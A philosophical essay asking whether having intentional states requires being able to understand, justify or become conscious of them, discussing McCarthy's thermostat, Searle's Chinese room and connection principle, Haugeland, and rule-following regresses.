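# Must a mind be able to explain its own representations? Articulability requirements on intentionality

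## What intentional states are, and what a requirement of articulability adds

Intentionality is a mental state's property of being about something, as a fear may be about dogs or a memory about last summer. Franz Brentano put the notion at the centre of the philosophy of mind in 1874, when he proposed that all mental states, and nothing else, have it. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* uses the image of a bow that the mind can aim at different targets. Intentionality does not mean doing something on purpose. An intention to go shopping is one intentional state among many, along with beliefs, hopes and hatreds.

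Almost all philosophers accept that adult humans have intentional states, but they disagree about what a creature must be able to do to have them. Several have held that a state is about something only if its bearer can do something further with it, such as make sense of it, bring it to consciousness, justify it, or break it into parts that recombine. Any claim of this kind is an articulability requirement. The strength of the requirement affects what counts as having beliefs. A demanding version excludes infants and animals, while a weak one seems to include even a central heating system.

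### One belief about a shop

Suppose Ruth believes that the corner shop closes at six, but the owner now locks up at half past five. Ruth is mistaken, whereas a puddle outside the shop cannot be mistaken about anything. Her belief is still about the shop's hours, and it is a mistake only because it is about them.

Her belief may even concern something that does not exist. Perhaps a friend invented the shop as a joke and described it so well that Ruth planned her evening round it. This feature puzzled Brentano. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, there has to be a Caesar, but in a passage of 1911 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Brentano observed that when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, makes a similar allowance for the name "Zeus", which counts as a case of intentionality because it purports to be about something,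 although it fails. (Not everyone would say that the joke leaves Ruth with the same thought she would have had about a real shop. On one influential view a thought about a particular thing is available only if the thing exists, and Ruth then has at most the general thought that there is a shop of a certain description.)

The belief also presents the shop in one way and not in others. Ruth's grandfather was born in that building, but nobody has told her. She believes that the shop closes at six, but she does not believe that her grandfather's birthplace closes at six. By contrast, anyone who kicks the door of the shop also kicks the door of the birthplace, whether or not they know that the two are the same building. In philosophers' usual example, someone can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, if she does not realise that both names refer to the same planet.

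The content of a state is what it represents, or how it represents things as being. The content of Ruth's belief determines what would have to be the case for the belief to be true. Reference is narrower, and here it is only the shop. In an example Speaks borrows from Quine, the animals with hearts are the same animals as those with kidneys, but calling Dolly the sheep a creature with a heart says something different about her than calling her a creature with a kidney.

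Ruth believes that the shop closes at six, and the whole "that" clause gives the content of her belief. She could also hope or doubt that the shop closes at six. States whose content takes this form are called propositional attitudes. A concept is a constituent of such thoughts or, on another usage, the ability to think of a thing or property. The same concept can occur in many thoughts, so Ruth can also use her concept of closing to think about museums. This leaves open whether the physical state underlying her belief has separate parts, one for the shop and one for closing, and Speaks reports that contemporary theorists disagree about this.

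The owner has written "open until six" on a card in the window. The card is also about closing time, but only because of the people who write and read such cards. Its intentionality is derived, like that of the pictures and signposts that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, or of the needle on a fuel gauge. Ruth's belief appears to have original intentionality, which does not come from any other intentional phenomenon. Articulability requirements concern the original kind, so they do not require a card to be able to justify what is written on it.

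### Whose state is it?

When Ruth believes that the shop closes at six, the belief belongs to her as a whole and not to any part of her. But when cognitive scientists write that the early visual system "judges" depth from the disparity between the two retinal images, they attribute the judging to a mechanism inside her. Facts about the whole subject are called personal, and facts about such mechanisms are called subpersonal. Daniel Dennett introduced the terms in 1969. Drayson recounts in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that Dennett was separating kinds of explanation, and that later philosophers adapted the distinction to other purposes. The Pittsburgh school, for example, used it to separate explanations of how people ought to think, as rational beings, from scientific accounts of how their brains work.

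Philosophers disagree about what places a state at the personal level, and the dispute over articulability is partly the same disagreement. One proposal is that the person must be consciously aware of the state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a good reason to doubt this: most people believe that oranges are not green without ever having considered the matter, let alone said so. They pass over the oranges when someone asks for green fruit, and that seems to be enough for them to have the belief. Likewise, most English speakers put "cute old purple house" in the right order without knowing they have this ability. The rival proposal is that the state must be integrated into the person's behaviour, but it is unclear how much integration is enough and whether reflexes count.

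Some writers also use "person" to mean a rational, reflective agent whom others can hold responsible. In that sense, personal-level explanations do not seem to apply to infants or other animals. But this follows from the definition of "person" and does not settle whether an infant's states are about anything.

### The schema

The proposals differ a good deal, but all of them fit one form:

> A state of X has content only if X can do A with it.

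X is the bearer, which may be a person, an animal or a machine. Four things can vary.

- Which states the claim covers: every representation, including those in the visual system, or only perceptions, or only beliefs. Some conditions are plausible only for knowledge.
- Which ability A is. It might be letting the state guide action, finding it intelligible, giving a reason for it, or recombining its parts.
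- How strong the "can" is. X might have to do A in fact, or be able to do it when someone asks, or merely be such that it could in principle.
- Whether the ability must concern this very state, or whether X need only be a creature that can do A with some of its states.

Hardly anyone would reject the requirement that Ruth believes the shop closes at six only if that belief can make some difference to what she does or thinks. A second requirement differs only in the ability it demands, so that she has the belief only if she can give a reason for it. Ruth learned the closing time years ago and has forgotten from whom. When a neighbour asks why she thinks the shop closes at six, she shrugs, but she still starts hurrying at twenty to six. Under the second requirement she has no such belief, and its defenders must explain her hurrying in some other way.

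The range of states the requirement covers matters as much as the ability it demands. If the ability is giving reasons and the requirement applies only to knowledge, then Ruth does not *know* when the shop closes unless she can back up her belief. That thesis is familiar in epistemology, though disputed, and it does not affect the content of her belief. Applied to all representations, the requirement becomes extravagant. Her visual system's estimate of the distance to the kerb would represent no distance, because Ruth is unaware of the estimate and can offer no grounds for it.

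If "can" meant that people must actually give reasons for each belief, the requirement would rule out almost every belief that almost everyone holds. Reading it as "could in principle" makes the requirement much weaker, and how much weaker depends on what has to stay fixed. Ruth meets it, for example, if she may first recover a lost memory. John Searle's connection principle, the claim that every unconscious intentional state must in principle be accessible to consciousness, depends heavily on the phrase "in principle".

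Finally, suppose that Ruth only has to be able to give reasons for some of her beliefs. She passes even though she shrugs about this one, while her newborn nephew still fails. A defender of a demanding condition should probably prefer this version, since forgotten sources no longer count against it. But the defender must then explain why a general ability to give reasons should matter to a belief for which Ruth can give none.

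### The thermostat

Ruth's case shows that some conditions exclude too much. The standard example of conditions that exclude too little is a thermostat described by the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. It switches the heat on one degree below the set temperature and off one degree above it, and does nothing in between. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, such as beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo or about its own beliefs. He also saw no need to credit it with understanding the concept "too cold", since the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" is "a part of our language, not its".

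McCarthy admitted that people can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he was partly trying to provoke. He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He also pointed out that the same belief description applies to thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

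The thermostat meets the schema's mild condition, that a state must be able to make a difference to what its bearer does, because its "too cold" state turns on the furnace. This doesn't show that it has beliefs, since the schema gives only necessary conditions. Treating the mild condition as sufficient would turn a near truism about Ruth into the startling claim that a thermostat has beliefs. If A is giving reasons, the thermostat fails, and the fourth variable doesn't help, because the thermostat gives no reasons for any of its other states either. The only complication is the phrase "in principle", because an engineer could attach a log of readings and a speech synthesiser, and the device would then produce a passable justification for switching on the heat. If "in principle" covers rebuilding the bearer, the condition excludes nothing, so a usable version has to hold the bearer's present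 make-up more or less fixed.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) rejects the idea that thermostats have beliefs. Searle argued that people say thermostats perceive changes in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that such talk is metaphor. Real beliefs, he said, have conditions under which they are satisfied, and they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, even superstitious. These features look like requirements, but he did not base his conclusion on them. For him, the study of mind begins from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and he said openly that he was asserting this without argument. McCarthy had announced that he would not try to answer objections of the form "Unless it also does X", which is the schema in its simplest form. The best-known exchange about thermostats therefore contains very little argument about what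 X should be.

The fact that thermostats have no beliefs does not show that believers must be able to explain themselves, because conditions that don't involve explaining also exclude thermostats. De Souza Filho, in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, starts from the idea that a system uses a state as a stand-in for some external feature when producing behaviour that can succeed or fail. He finds this too liberal by itself, because the kidneys use a hormone in this way to respond to concentrated blood. He therefore adds that the system must produce the same state whenever the feature is present, across a wide variety of stimulation at its sensors, as human vision does when a grey cup looks uniformly grey in patchy light. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", on which talk of belief is justified when an animal seeks food in many ways,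 after different triggers, and no single physiological explanation covers just those cases. A simple thermostat has one sensor and one mechanism, so it seems to meet neither condition.

### Having a state, detecting it and answering for it

The words "only if" in the schema make the ability a necessary condition for having content. This is easy to confuse with a test, which only provides evidence of content. When Ruth says that the shop closes at six and that her sister told her so, she gives excellent evidence of what she believes. If she lost her voice, she could no longer give that evidence, but she would still have the belief. McCarthy's criteria also treat speech as evidence. If a machine communicates, its assertions should be among the beliefs one ascribes to it (unless one also ascribes a goal that involves lying), but a machine does not have to communicate to be ascribed beliefs.

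Searle insisted on the same distinction when critics objected that people, too, show their understanding only through behaviour. He replied that the dispute is about what one attributes to others when one says they have a mental state, and that how one finds out is a separate matter. He credits dogs with mental states because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and because their eyes and skin are made of much the same stuff as human ones. Neither reason involves speech. De Souza Filho holds that the pattern of success in an organism's behaviour would be there even if no observer had ever existed. An inability to explain a state may therefore be some evidence that the state is missing, but proving that it is missing requires a separate argument that the ability is necessary for having the state.

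Being rational or responsible is a separate matter too. Suppose Ruth assures her neighbour that there is plenty of time, and the neighbour goes without bread. He can fairly complain that she should not have been so sure. He still assumes that she believed the shop closed at six, because an unfounded belief is still a belief with a content. A philosopher who wants to connect content with answerability can accept this and adopt the general version of the requirement instead, on which only a creature that can answer for some of its beliefs is open to such a complaint at all. That is a substantial position, and Ruth's lapse does not establish it.

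Philosophers have proposed three kinds of condition for a state to have content. The first is that the state must make sense to its bearer, who must have some grasp of what it is about. The second is that the bearer must be able to place the state in what Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, where states are justified or unjustified and not merely caused. The third is that the state must have parts that can be recombined, as in Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, which says that anyone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, provided they have the concepts of G and *b*.

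## Must a representation make sense to the one who has it?

Ruth's friend Nino wrote in Ruth's diary, in Georgian, that the shop closes at six. Ruth doesn't know Georgian, so the line is about the shop for Nino but not for Ruth, even though Ruth carries it around. Some philosophers think that a state inside a head or a machine could be in the same position. They hold that a state is about something for a system only if the system itself understands it, whether or not an onlooker does.

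The condition would be less interesting if onlookers could read whatever they liked into a system. In *Semantic Engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷", which look like gibberish. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen symbols it uses, and most of them produce more gibberish. On one reassignment every string in his sample is a true equation, and this one reads "1+1=2". Someone who finds that code can learn arithmetic from the machine and sometimes predict what it will print. The relation between the strings and the numbers is therefore real, but nothing in the example suggests that the machine has any idea of it. (On Daniel Dennett's account of intentional systems, behaviour that an onlooker can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs is all that having beliefs requires.)

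People who want more than this do not all want the same thing. "The system understands the state" could mean any of the following.

- The system *interprets* the state, by having a further thought about what it means. Ruth would come to understand the diary in this way if Nino translated the line for her.
- The system *uses the state with understanding*. Ruth does this with her own belief about the shop when she hurries at twenty to six, or changes her mind on finding the shutters down. She doesn't stop to consider what her belief means.
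- The content *matters* to the system, so that it cares whether it has got things right.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a system can use symbols correctly without understanding them is the Chinese room, which Searle published in 1980. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one example, a man in a restaurant is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they answer that he didn't, even though the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give answers of this kind. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such a story.

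He tested the view by imagining that his own mind worked as the program does. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese, so Chinese characters are just squiggles to him. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch arrives with more rules, which tell him what characters to hand back. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and what he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, and answers those in the ordinary way.

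To someone outside, the two sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English and not the Chinese. He has done everything the computer does, so the computer does not understand Chinese merely by running the program either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
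2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is mostly over the second premise. Searle says it is quite obvious that he would not understand Chinese. Larry Hauser objected that people can be wrong about this, and that the man in the room might understand Chinese without being aware of it. But the man's behavior is better evidence than his impression of himself, because he cannot do anything with the Chinese except hand over more of it. If a slip of paper said in Chinese that the building was on fire, he would match the shapes and hand back a reply expressing alarm, but he would not leave.

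When the man in the Chinese room reads about the hamburger in English, he knows what the words mean without translating the story into anything else. The example therefore contrasts using English symbols with understanding and using Chinese symbols without it. It doesn't support the idea that understanding consists in a separate act of interpretation.

It also doesn't show, by itself, that a state has no content for a system that fails to understand it. *Representation in classical computational theories* separates Searle's conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding from his conclusion that the symbols in a computer are not representations for the computer at all. Only the second bears directly on what it takes to have content. Searle argues for it on the grounds that a computer moves symbols about because of their shapes, whereas thoughts seem to affect one another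 because of what they are about. Ray Kurzweil replied that the same reasoning would show that brains understand nothing, since they work by manipulating neurotransmitter concentrations, which are meaningless in themselves. Searle holds that brains, unlike formal programs by themselves, have causal powers that produce intentionality. He regards this as an empirical fact about brains, but he does not say what those powers are.

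### Looking for understanding elsewhere

Many critics agree that the man understands no Chinese but deny that it matters. According to the systems reply, he is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of characters, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and even leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle also rejected the suggestion that a Chinese-speaking subsystem inside the man understands. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, because it can also be described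 as processing information.

The memorising answer assumes that if something in a person understands Chinese, the person does. Mental work in general doesn't follow this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's comparison with modules in the brain that solve tensor equations so that people can catch cricket balls, though many good fielders have never heard of a tensor. David Cole argued that the man would not be the author of the Chinese answers. If someone outside asked in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer would come from the program and its database and not from his own memories, so any understanding would belong to someone else. This shows that the man's ignorance is compatible with there being another subject who understands, but not that there is one. Searle was right that his critics' main evidence for one was the quality of the answers, and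 whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute.

Some of Searle's critics accept that a computer shut in a room doesn't know what a hamburger is, but propose putting the computer in a robot that can see, walk and eat. In response to this "robot reply", Searle imagined the man from his Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from a television camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong link between symbols and the world, and that it doesn't follow that every link is wrong. Fodor's logic is sound, though he did not claim to know what the right link was.

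Even the right link between a state and a thing might not be enough to make the state represent that thing. A compass needle depends on magnetic north whether or not anyone is looking. But *Representation in classical computational theories* points out that this dependence doesn't explain how the needle serves as a representation, which it does when someone uses its position to find north. We can likewise ask what the brain does with an inner state that makes the state stand for something. The answer cannot be that someone inside the head reads the state, since that reader would have to understand what he read.

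### Computers that don't care

Haugeland came to a conclusion about computers much like Searle's without accepting the Chinese room argument. In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he said that Searle was right about the man but that this was irrelevant, because nobody had ever suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. His own objection, first made in a 1979 essay, was that computers "don't give a damn". The course notes in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explain that, for Haugeland, computers have no sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish. Some stories make sense only to someone who knows guilt, shame or embarrassment, and a translator who missed why an incident was embarrassing could not properly translate an account of it.

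This is convincing for embarrassing stories, but nobody is embarrassed by the shop's closing time. Haugeland gave Pagondiotis a more general argument. A state can be about things only if it can be right or wrong about them, and which it is must depend on the things themselves. If such states could never fail, it would be empty to say that any of them succeeded. His example is science. A theory allows only some of the results that experiments might give, so it can conflict with observation. But a conflict puts no pressure on a theory if nobody minds it. Science therefore needs people committed to resolving such conflicts, some of whom must be prepared to give up the whole theory if their efforts keep failing.

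The weak step is from the possibility of error to caring about error. Suppose Ruth thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and doesn't care whether it is. She is still wrong. Haugeland can reply that she cares about getting some things right, and that this is enough. He requires the deeper responsibility, the readiness to give up a whole theory, only "at least sometimes and in some people". He also presents it as a prerequisite for the kind of original intentionality that, so far as anyone knows, is distinctive of human beings. An ape's or a baby's states might then be about things in some other way. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin 2025) defends the broader claim that care and the capacity for responsibility make any understanding possible. This claim extends to all content only with the further premise that nothing has content without understanding.

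In *Semantic Engines*, Haugeland had already described the pattern that both his argument and Searle's follow. He called it the "hollow shell" strategy: however well a machine acts as if it understands, it doesn't really understand, because it lacks X. Caring has one advantage over unspecified causal powers as a candidate for X. We can at least say what difference caring makes, since a creature that cares whether it is right will look again when something seems off.

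### The regress of interpretation

The man in Searle's Chinese room seems to need an interpretation of the symbols. With a good Chinese–English dictionary, he would soon understand the story. *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, by Moisl, summarises Charles Peirce as holding that every sign involves a signifier, something it signifies, and an interpreter who connects the two. Searle wrote in 1989 that formal symbols have no meaning except what someone outside the system gives them.

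This is a reasonable account of marks on paper. As an account of all content it leads to a regress:

1. A state has content for a system only because the system interprets it.
2. To interpret a state is to represent it as meaning something.
3. So the interpretation is itself a state with content.
4. The system must therefore interpret the interpretation, and then interpret that, and so on without end.
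5. If each state in such a series has to get its content from the next, none of them ever gets any.
6. So no state has content.

Some states do have content, so the argument must contain a mistake, which is to treat translation as the source of understanding. The dictionary helps the man only because he already understands English. A dictionary from Chinese into Georgian would not help him, because a translation can only extend his understanding of one set of symbols to another.

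Searle could avoid the regress by restricting the claim about interpretation to public signs and formal symbols, and saying that thoughts have original intentionality and need no interpreter. But he would then be giving up interpretation as a condition on content in general. Someone else might say that a thought interprets itself. But a thought can do that only if it already has content, and the question was how it got that content. Or perhaps thoughts interpret one another in a large circle. This would avoid an endless series, but it would not explain how any thoughts in the circle get content in the first place.

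#### Carroll's tortoise

A similar regress is well known in the theory of inference. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same. It does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and it asks Achilles to force it, logically, to accept (Z).

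Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has him write it in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. It suggests that one also needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles keeps adding premises of this kind to the notebook, and the Tortoise never accepts Z.

Carroll left the moral to his readers, who usually take it to be that drawing a conclusion is something a thinker does, and that adding another premise is no substitute for doing it. If Ruth had to accept a statement that the inference is correct before she could move from "it's half past six" and "the shop closes at six" to "the shop is shut", she would never reach that conclusion.

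#### Ryle on intelligent action

Gilbert Ryle extended the point from inference to intelligent behaviour. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers how to do it and then applies what she has considered. People can consider well or badly, so if considering intelligently also required a prior act of considering, nobody could ever start. At some point a chess player must play intelligently without first considering how. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing truths about it.

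Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed this conclusion in "Knowing How" (2001). They argued that someone can act on her knowledge of a truth without considering it in a separate act. Carl Ginet had given the example of a person who automatically opens a door by turning the knob. She uses her knowledge that turning it opens the door, but she does not run the proposition through her mind. If Stanley and Williamson are right, knowing how may be a kind of knowing that. But their defence relies on Ryle's point that knowledge can guide an action without being consulted, and this is the part of his argument that matters for the question of content.

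#### Wittgenstein on following a rule

Carroll and Ryle show that someone who needed a further thought every time would never get started. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein added that a further thought would not settle anything even if she had it. He describes a pupil who is taught the series of even numbers and continues it correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When told that this is wrong, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can interpret the new explanation in an unintended way too. If only an interpretation guides him, anything he writes will fit the rule on some interpretation, so nothing he writes can be right or wrong.

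Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is "not an interpretation", and that it shows in what people call following the rule or going against it in each case. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), took the passage to raise a sceptical problem about whether there is any fact about what someone means. But Wittgenstein wrote that the paradox behind this problem rests on a misunderstanding, and it is more natural to read him as rejecting the assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. This leaves open what makes one way of applying a rule correct. Robert Brandom later answered that question by appealing to norms that are implicit in what people do before anyone states them.

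### What survives the regress

The regress refutes the view that a state gets its content from the system's interpreting it, but not the weaker claim that a system with contentful states must be *able* to interpret them. A system can have that ability without using it, so the weaker claim doesn't require an endless series of actual interpretations. But if content does not come from interpretation, it is unclear why the ability to interpret should be necessary for content. And if the weaker claim also covers the interpretations themselves, it requires the ability to have thoughts about thoughts about thoughts, through more levels than any human being can follow.

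Using a state with understanding works better as a requirement, provided that it doesn't involve interpreting the state. If Ruth uses her belief with understanding only because she also knows, in a separate thought, what the belief is about, she must understand that thought too, and the regress starts again. Understanding must therefore consist, at some level, of abilities that are not themselves representations. Searle holds a similar view. Ressler (2003), in *Connectionism and the Intentionality of the Programmer*, explains that for Searle representations have meaning only against what he calls the Background, capacities and practices, such as seeing and eating, that do not represent anything. Hubert Dreyfus similarly argued that every context a programmer spells out depends on a further context, so the process has to end with what the creature already is. Haugeland also told Pagondiotis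 that much of people's grasp of the world, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, has no cognitive content.

This makes the condition much weaker. A dog that hears its lead come off the hook runs to the door, and after enough false alarms it stops running. It has some ability to use what it hears and to adjust when no walk follows, though it can't explain any of this. The man in the Chinese room still fails the condition because he can only exchange the characters for others. We can therefore require that a state make sense to its bearer, and still conclude that the man doesn't understand the characters, without requiring anyone to explain anything. Defenders of this requirement still need to specify how much ability is enough.

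The regress is also no problem for the idea that content must matter to the system, if mattering means something like being moved by failure to try something else, as when a hungry animal finds no food in one place and looks in another. Responsibility in Haugeland's sense requires more. A scientist who considers giving up a theory must already think of it as a theory and see that it may be false. Those thoughts have content, so a scientist's responsibility for her theories can't be the source of all content.

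## Must an intentional state be open to consciousness?

People keep their beliefs while they sleep. In a dreamless sleep, Ruth still believes that the corner shop closes at six, although she isn't thinking about anything. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle asked what fact about such a sleeper makes it true that she has this belief. His answer was the connection principle, that every unconscious intentional state must in principle be accessible to consciousness. He had argued for it at length in 1989 and published a condensed version of the argument in 1990.

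The principle covers all intentional states, and the ability it requires is modest. Ruth needn't be able to describe or justify her belief. She needn't even be a reliable observer of her own mind, since Searle rejects the idea that people know their conscious states infallibly or by an inner kind of perception. A dog with conscious experiences could satisfy the principle. But the principle excludes much of what cognitive scientists attribute to people's minds, including rules of grammar that no speaker could become aware of.

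### Wanting water but not H2O

Ruth believes that the shop closes at six without believing that her grandfather's birthplace does, even though they are the same building, because her belief presents the building as a shop. Searle calls this feature of a state its aspectual shape. He thinks every perception, belief and desire presents its object under some aspects and not others, and these aspects help to make the state the one it is. A man may want a glass of water, for example, without wanting a glass of H2O. The difference has to matter to the man himself, because he wants one and not the other from his own point of view.

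The 1990 argument has six steps. The first includes the claim that people speak literally when they attribute unconscious beliefs and desires to one another. The 1992 version makes that claim a separate step.

1. Intrinsic intentionality differs from "as-if" intentionality, and only the intrinsic kind is mental. Unconscious beliefs and desires have the intrinsic kind.
2. Every state with intrinsic intentionality has an aspectual shape.
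3. No description of behaviour or neurophysiology can fully capture an aspectual shape.
4. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists entirely of neurophysiology.
5. So an unconscious intentional state must be a state that is a possible conscious thought or experience.
6. So what exists while the state is unconscious is some objective feature of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts.

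The distinction in step 1 is meant to exclude things like rivers. Water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route, and Searle thinks that anyone who takes this literally will end up treating everything as mental.

Step 3 is the most contentious. Anything the man does to get water is also a way of getting H2O, so his behaviour can't determine that he wants water and not H2O. Asking him doesn't help either. If he says yes to "Do you want water?" and no to "Do you want H2O?", his answers settle the matter only if he means the same by these words as the questioner does. Searle is drawing on W. V. Quine's argument that nothing in a speaker's behaviour determines whether a word means "rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Searle concludes that there could be no intentional zombie, a creature that acts on beliefs and desires but can never be conscious, because nothing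 would determine the aspects under which it wanted or believed anything.

Searle argues that a description of the man's brain, like a description of his behaviour, is not itself a description of wanting water as opposed to H2O. He accepts that neurophysiological facts are causally sufficient for all mental facts, and he allows that a perfect science of the brain might let someone tell from a scan that the man wants water. But whoever read the scan would have to rely on a law connecting that pattern of firing with that desire.

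This leaves Searle with a puzzle about Ruth. While she sleeps, only neurophysiological events are going on in her head, and at that level there are no aspectual shapes, yet her belief has one. Searle answers that the belief has its shape because her brain can cause a conscious thought with that shape. A bottle of poison on a shelf is poison because of what it can do, even when it isn't poisoning anyone, and Ruth's sleeping brain contains a belief in much the same way. Repression or brain damage may prevent the conscious thought from ever occurring, but Searle still counts such a state as accessible in principle. He denies only that there is a "deep unconscious" of intentional states that could not be conscious even in principle.

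### Rules that nobody could be aware of

In the Ponzo illusion, two horizontal lines of equal length lie one above the other between two lines that converge towards the top, and the upper one looks longer. According to a standard (though disputed) explanation, the viewer unconsciously takes the convergence as a sign of distance. She then infers that the upper line must be larger, because it is farther away but takes up as much of the retinal image as the lower one. Searle holds that nobody makes these inferences, because nobody can become conscious of making them. In his view, the brain makes people consciously see the upper line as farther away and larger, without any further mental process.

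Searle makes the same point about how people keep their eyes on the road in a bouncing car. Their eyes turn in their sockets to cancel the movements of the head, as if they were following a rule, and the system even adapts when they put on magnifying spectacles. But no rule is involved. Fluid moving in the inner ear triggers nerve signals that pass through the brain stem and cerebellum to the eye muscles. Searle compares explaining these eye movements by unconscious rules to the old idea that a plant turns its leaves to the sun because it wants to survive. In fact, the hormone auxin turns the leaves, and plants that turn them are more likely to survive.

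The eye reflex is a good example for Searle, but perhaps because we know the mechanism and talk of a rule adds nothing to it, rather than because the supposed rule is inaccessible to consciousness. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, reaches a partly similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. He argues that psychologists can explain many processes, including early perception, as computations without mentioning content, provided that the processes are largely isolated from the rest of what the person knows. But he thinks that they need content to explain how the mind processes the sounds of speech. Where an explanation doesn't need content, Knoll leaves open whether the state has any. So someone can share Searle's suspicion of unconscious inferences in vision and still think that speakers unconsciously represent features of their language.

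### Would it still be the same state?

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, tried to find a version of the principle that was plausible and that also contradicted something cognitive scientists believe. This proved difficult. Linguists have conscious thoughts about the very rules that, on their theories, speakers represent unconsciously. If the principle required only that *some* state with the same content could be conscious, linguists could happily accept it. It has to say that the very state that is unconscious in a speaker could have been conscious, and that the laws of nature allow this. (Even then the conflict isn't certain. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that would let people introspect their grammar. It would put many linguists out of work, but they don't think it would refute linguistics.)

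Their objection to this version starts from the claim that a mental state of one kind could not have been a state of another kind. Someone's doubt that it will rain, for example, could not have been a belief that it will rain. What makes a state a doubt or a belief depends at least partly on what it does in the person's mental life, and becoming conscious changes what a state does. Becoming conscious might therefore change what kind of state it is. In that case, a different state would have replaced the unconscious one, which would not itself have become conscious.

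Fodor and Lepore's example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this state guess the word's first letter, number of syllables and stress pattern far better than chance. One explanation is that every word a person knows has a mental representation with its own level of activation. The representation can influence guesses at low levels, but the person can recall the word only when the level crosses a threshold. The difference between having a word on the tip of one's tongue and remembering it is so great that perhaps no event of the first kind could have been an event of the second, just as a whisper perhaps could not have been a shout. Fodor and Lepore don't claim to know whether this is so. They argue that the connection principle rules it out and that Searle gives no reason for ruling it out.

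Searle's best reply is that the state doesn't need to survive, because his conclusion is about what the unconscious state can *cause*. It is enough that the representation of the word can cause a conscious recollection of it. He replied this way to Fodor and Lepore in 1994. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, quotes him as writing that talk of unconscious mental states "is talk of the causal powers of the system". Searle must also insist that the conscious thought has the same content as the unconscious state. Otherwise the processes behind the Ponzo illusion would qualify too, since they cause conscious experiences.

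González-Castán doubts that anything mental remains on this account while Ruth is asleep. A seed can produce a tree, but nobody would call a seed an unconscious tree. He suggests that "unconscious" in Searle's "unconscious mental state" sometimes works like "false" in "false diamond", which describes something that isn't a diamond. Searle can answer that poison is still poison while it sits on the shelf, and that having a belief while asleep just is having a brain with a certain power. That seems fair, but ascribing content then becomes a way of picking out a brain state by one of its effects. Since linguists pick out states by their effects on speech, it is no longer obvious why only effects on consciousness should count.

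### Ludwig's dilemma

Fodor and Lepore complained that Searle didn't explain why potential consciousness, rather than relative humidity or the time of day, should distinguish real intentionality from the imitation. In *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, Ludwig (1993) located the gap more exactly. He believes that the connection principle is true but that Searle's argument doesn't establish it.

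Searle needs the claim that what happens in Ruth's brain while she sleeps is not sufficient to give her belief its aspectual shape. If it were sufficient, he would not need to mention conscious thoughts. Suppose first that he means "not logically sufficient", so that no description of her brain entails that she is thinking of the building as a shop. Her brain could still produce the aspectual shape by the laws of nature, as it produces everything else in her mind. On this reading, the argument gives no reason to bring in consciousness.

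Suppose instead that Searle means "not causally sufficient". If neurophysiology never suffices for aspectual shape, then it does not suffice for the aspectual shape of conscious thoughts, but Searle says that it does. If only the neurophysiology of unconscious states is insufficient, then he has assumed what he set out to prove, since people who believe in a deep unconscious think that the brain can produce states with content that could never be conscious.

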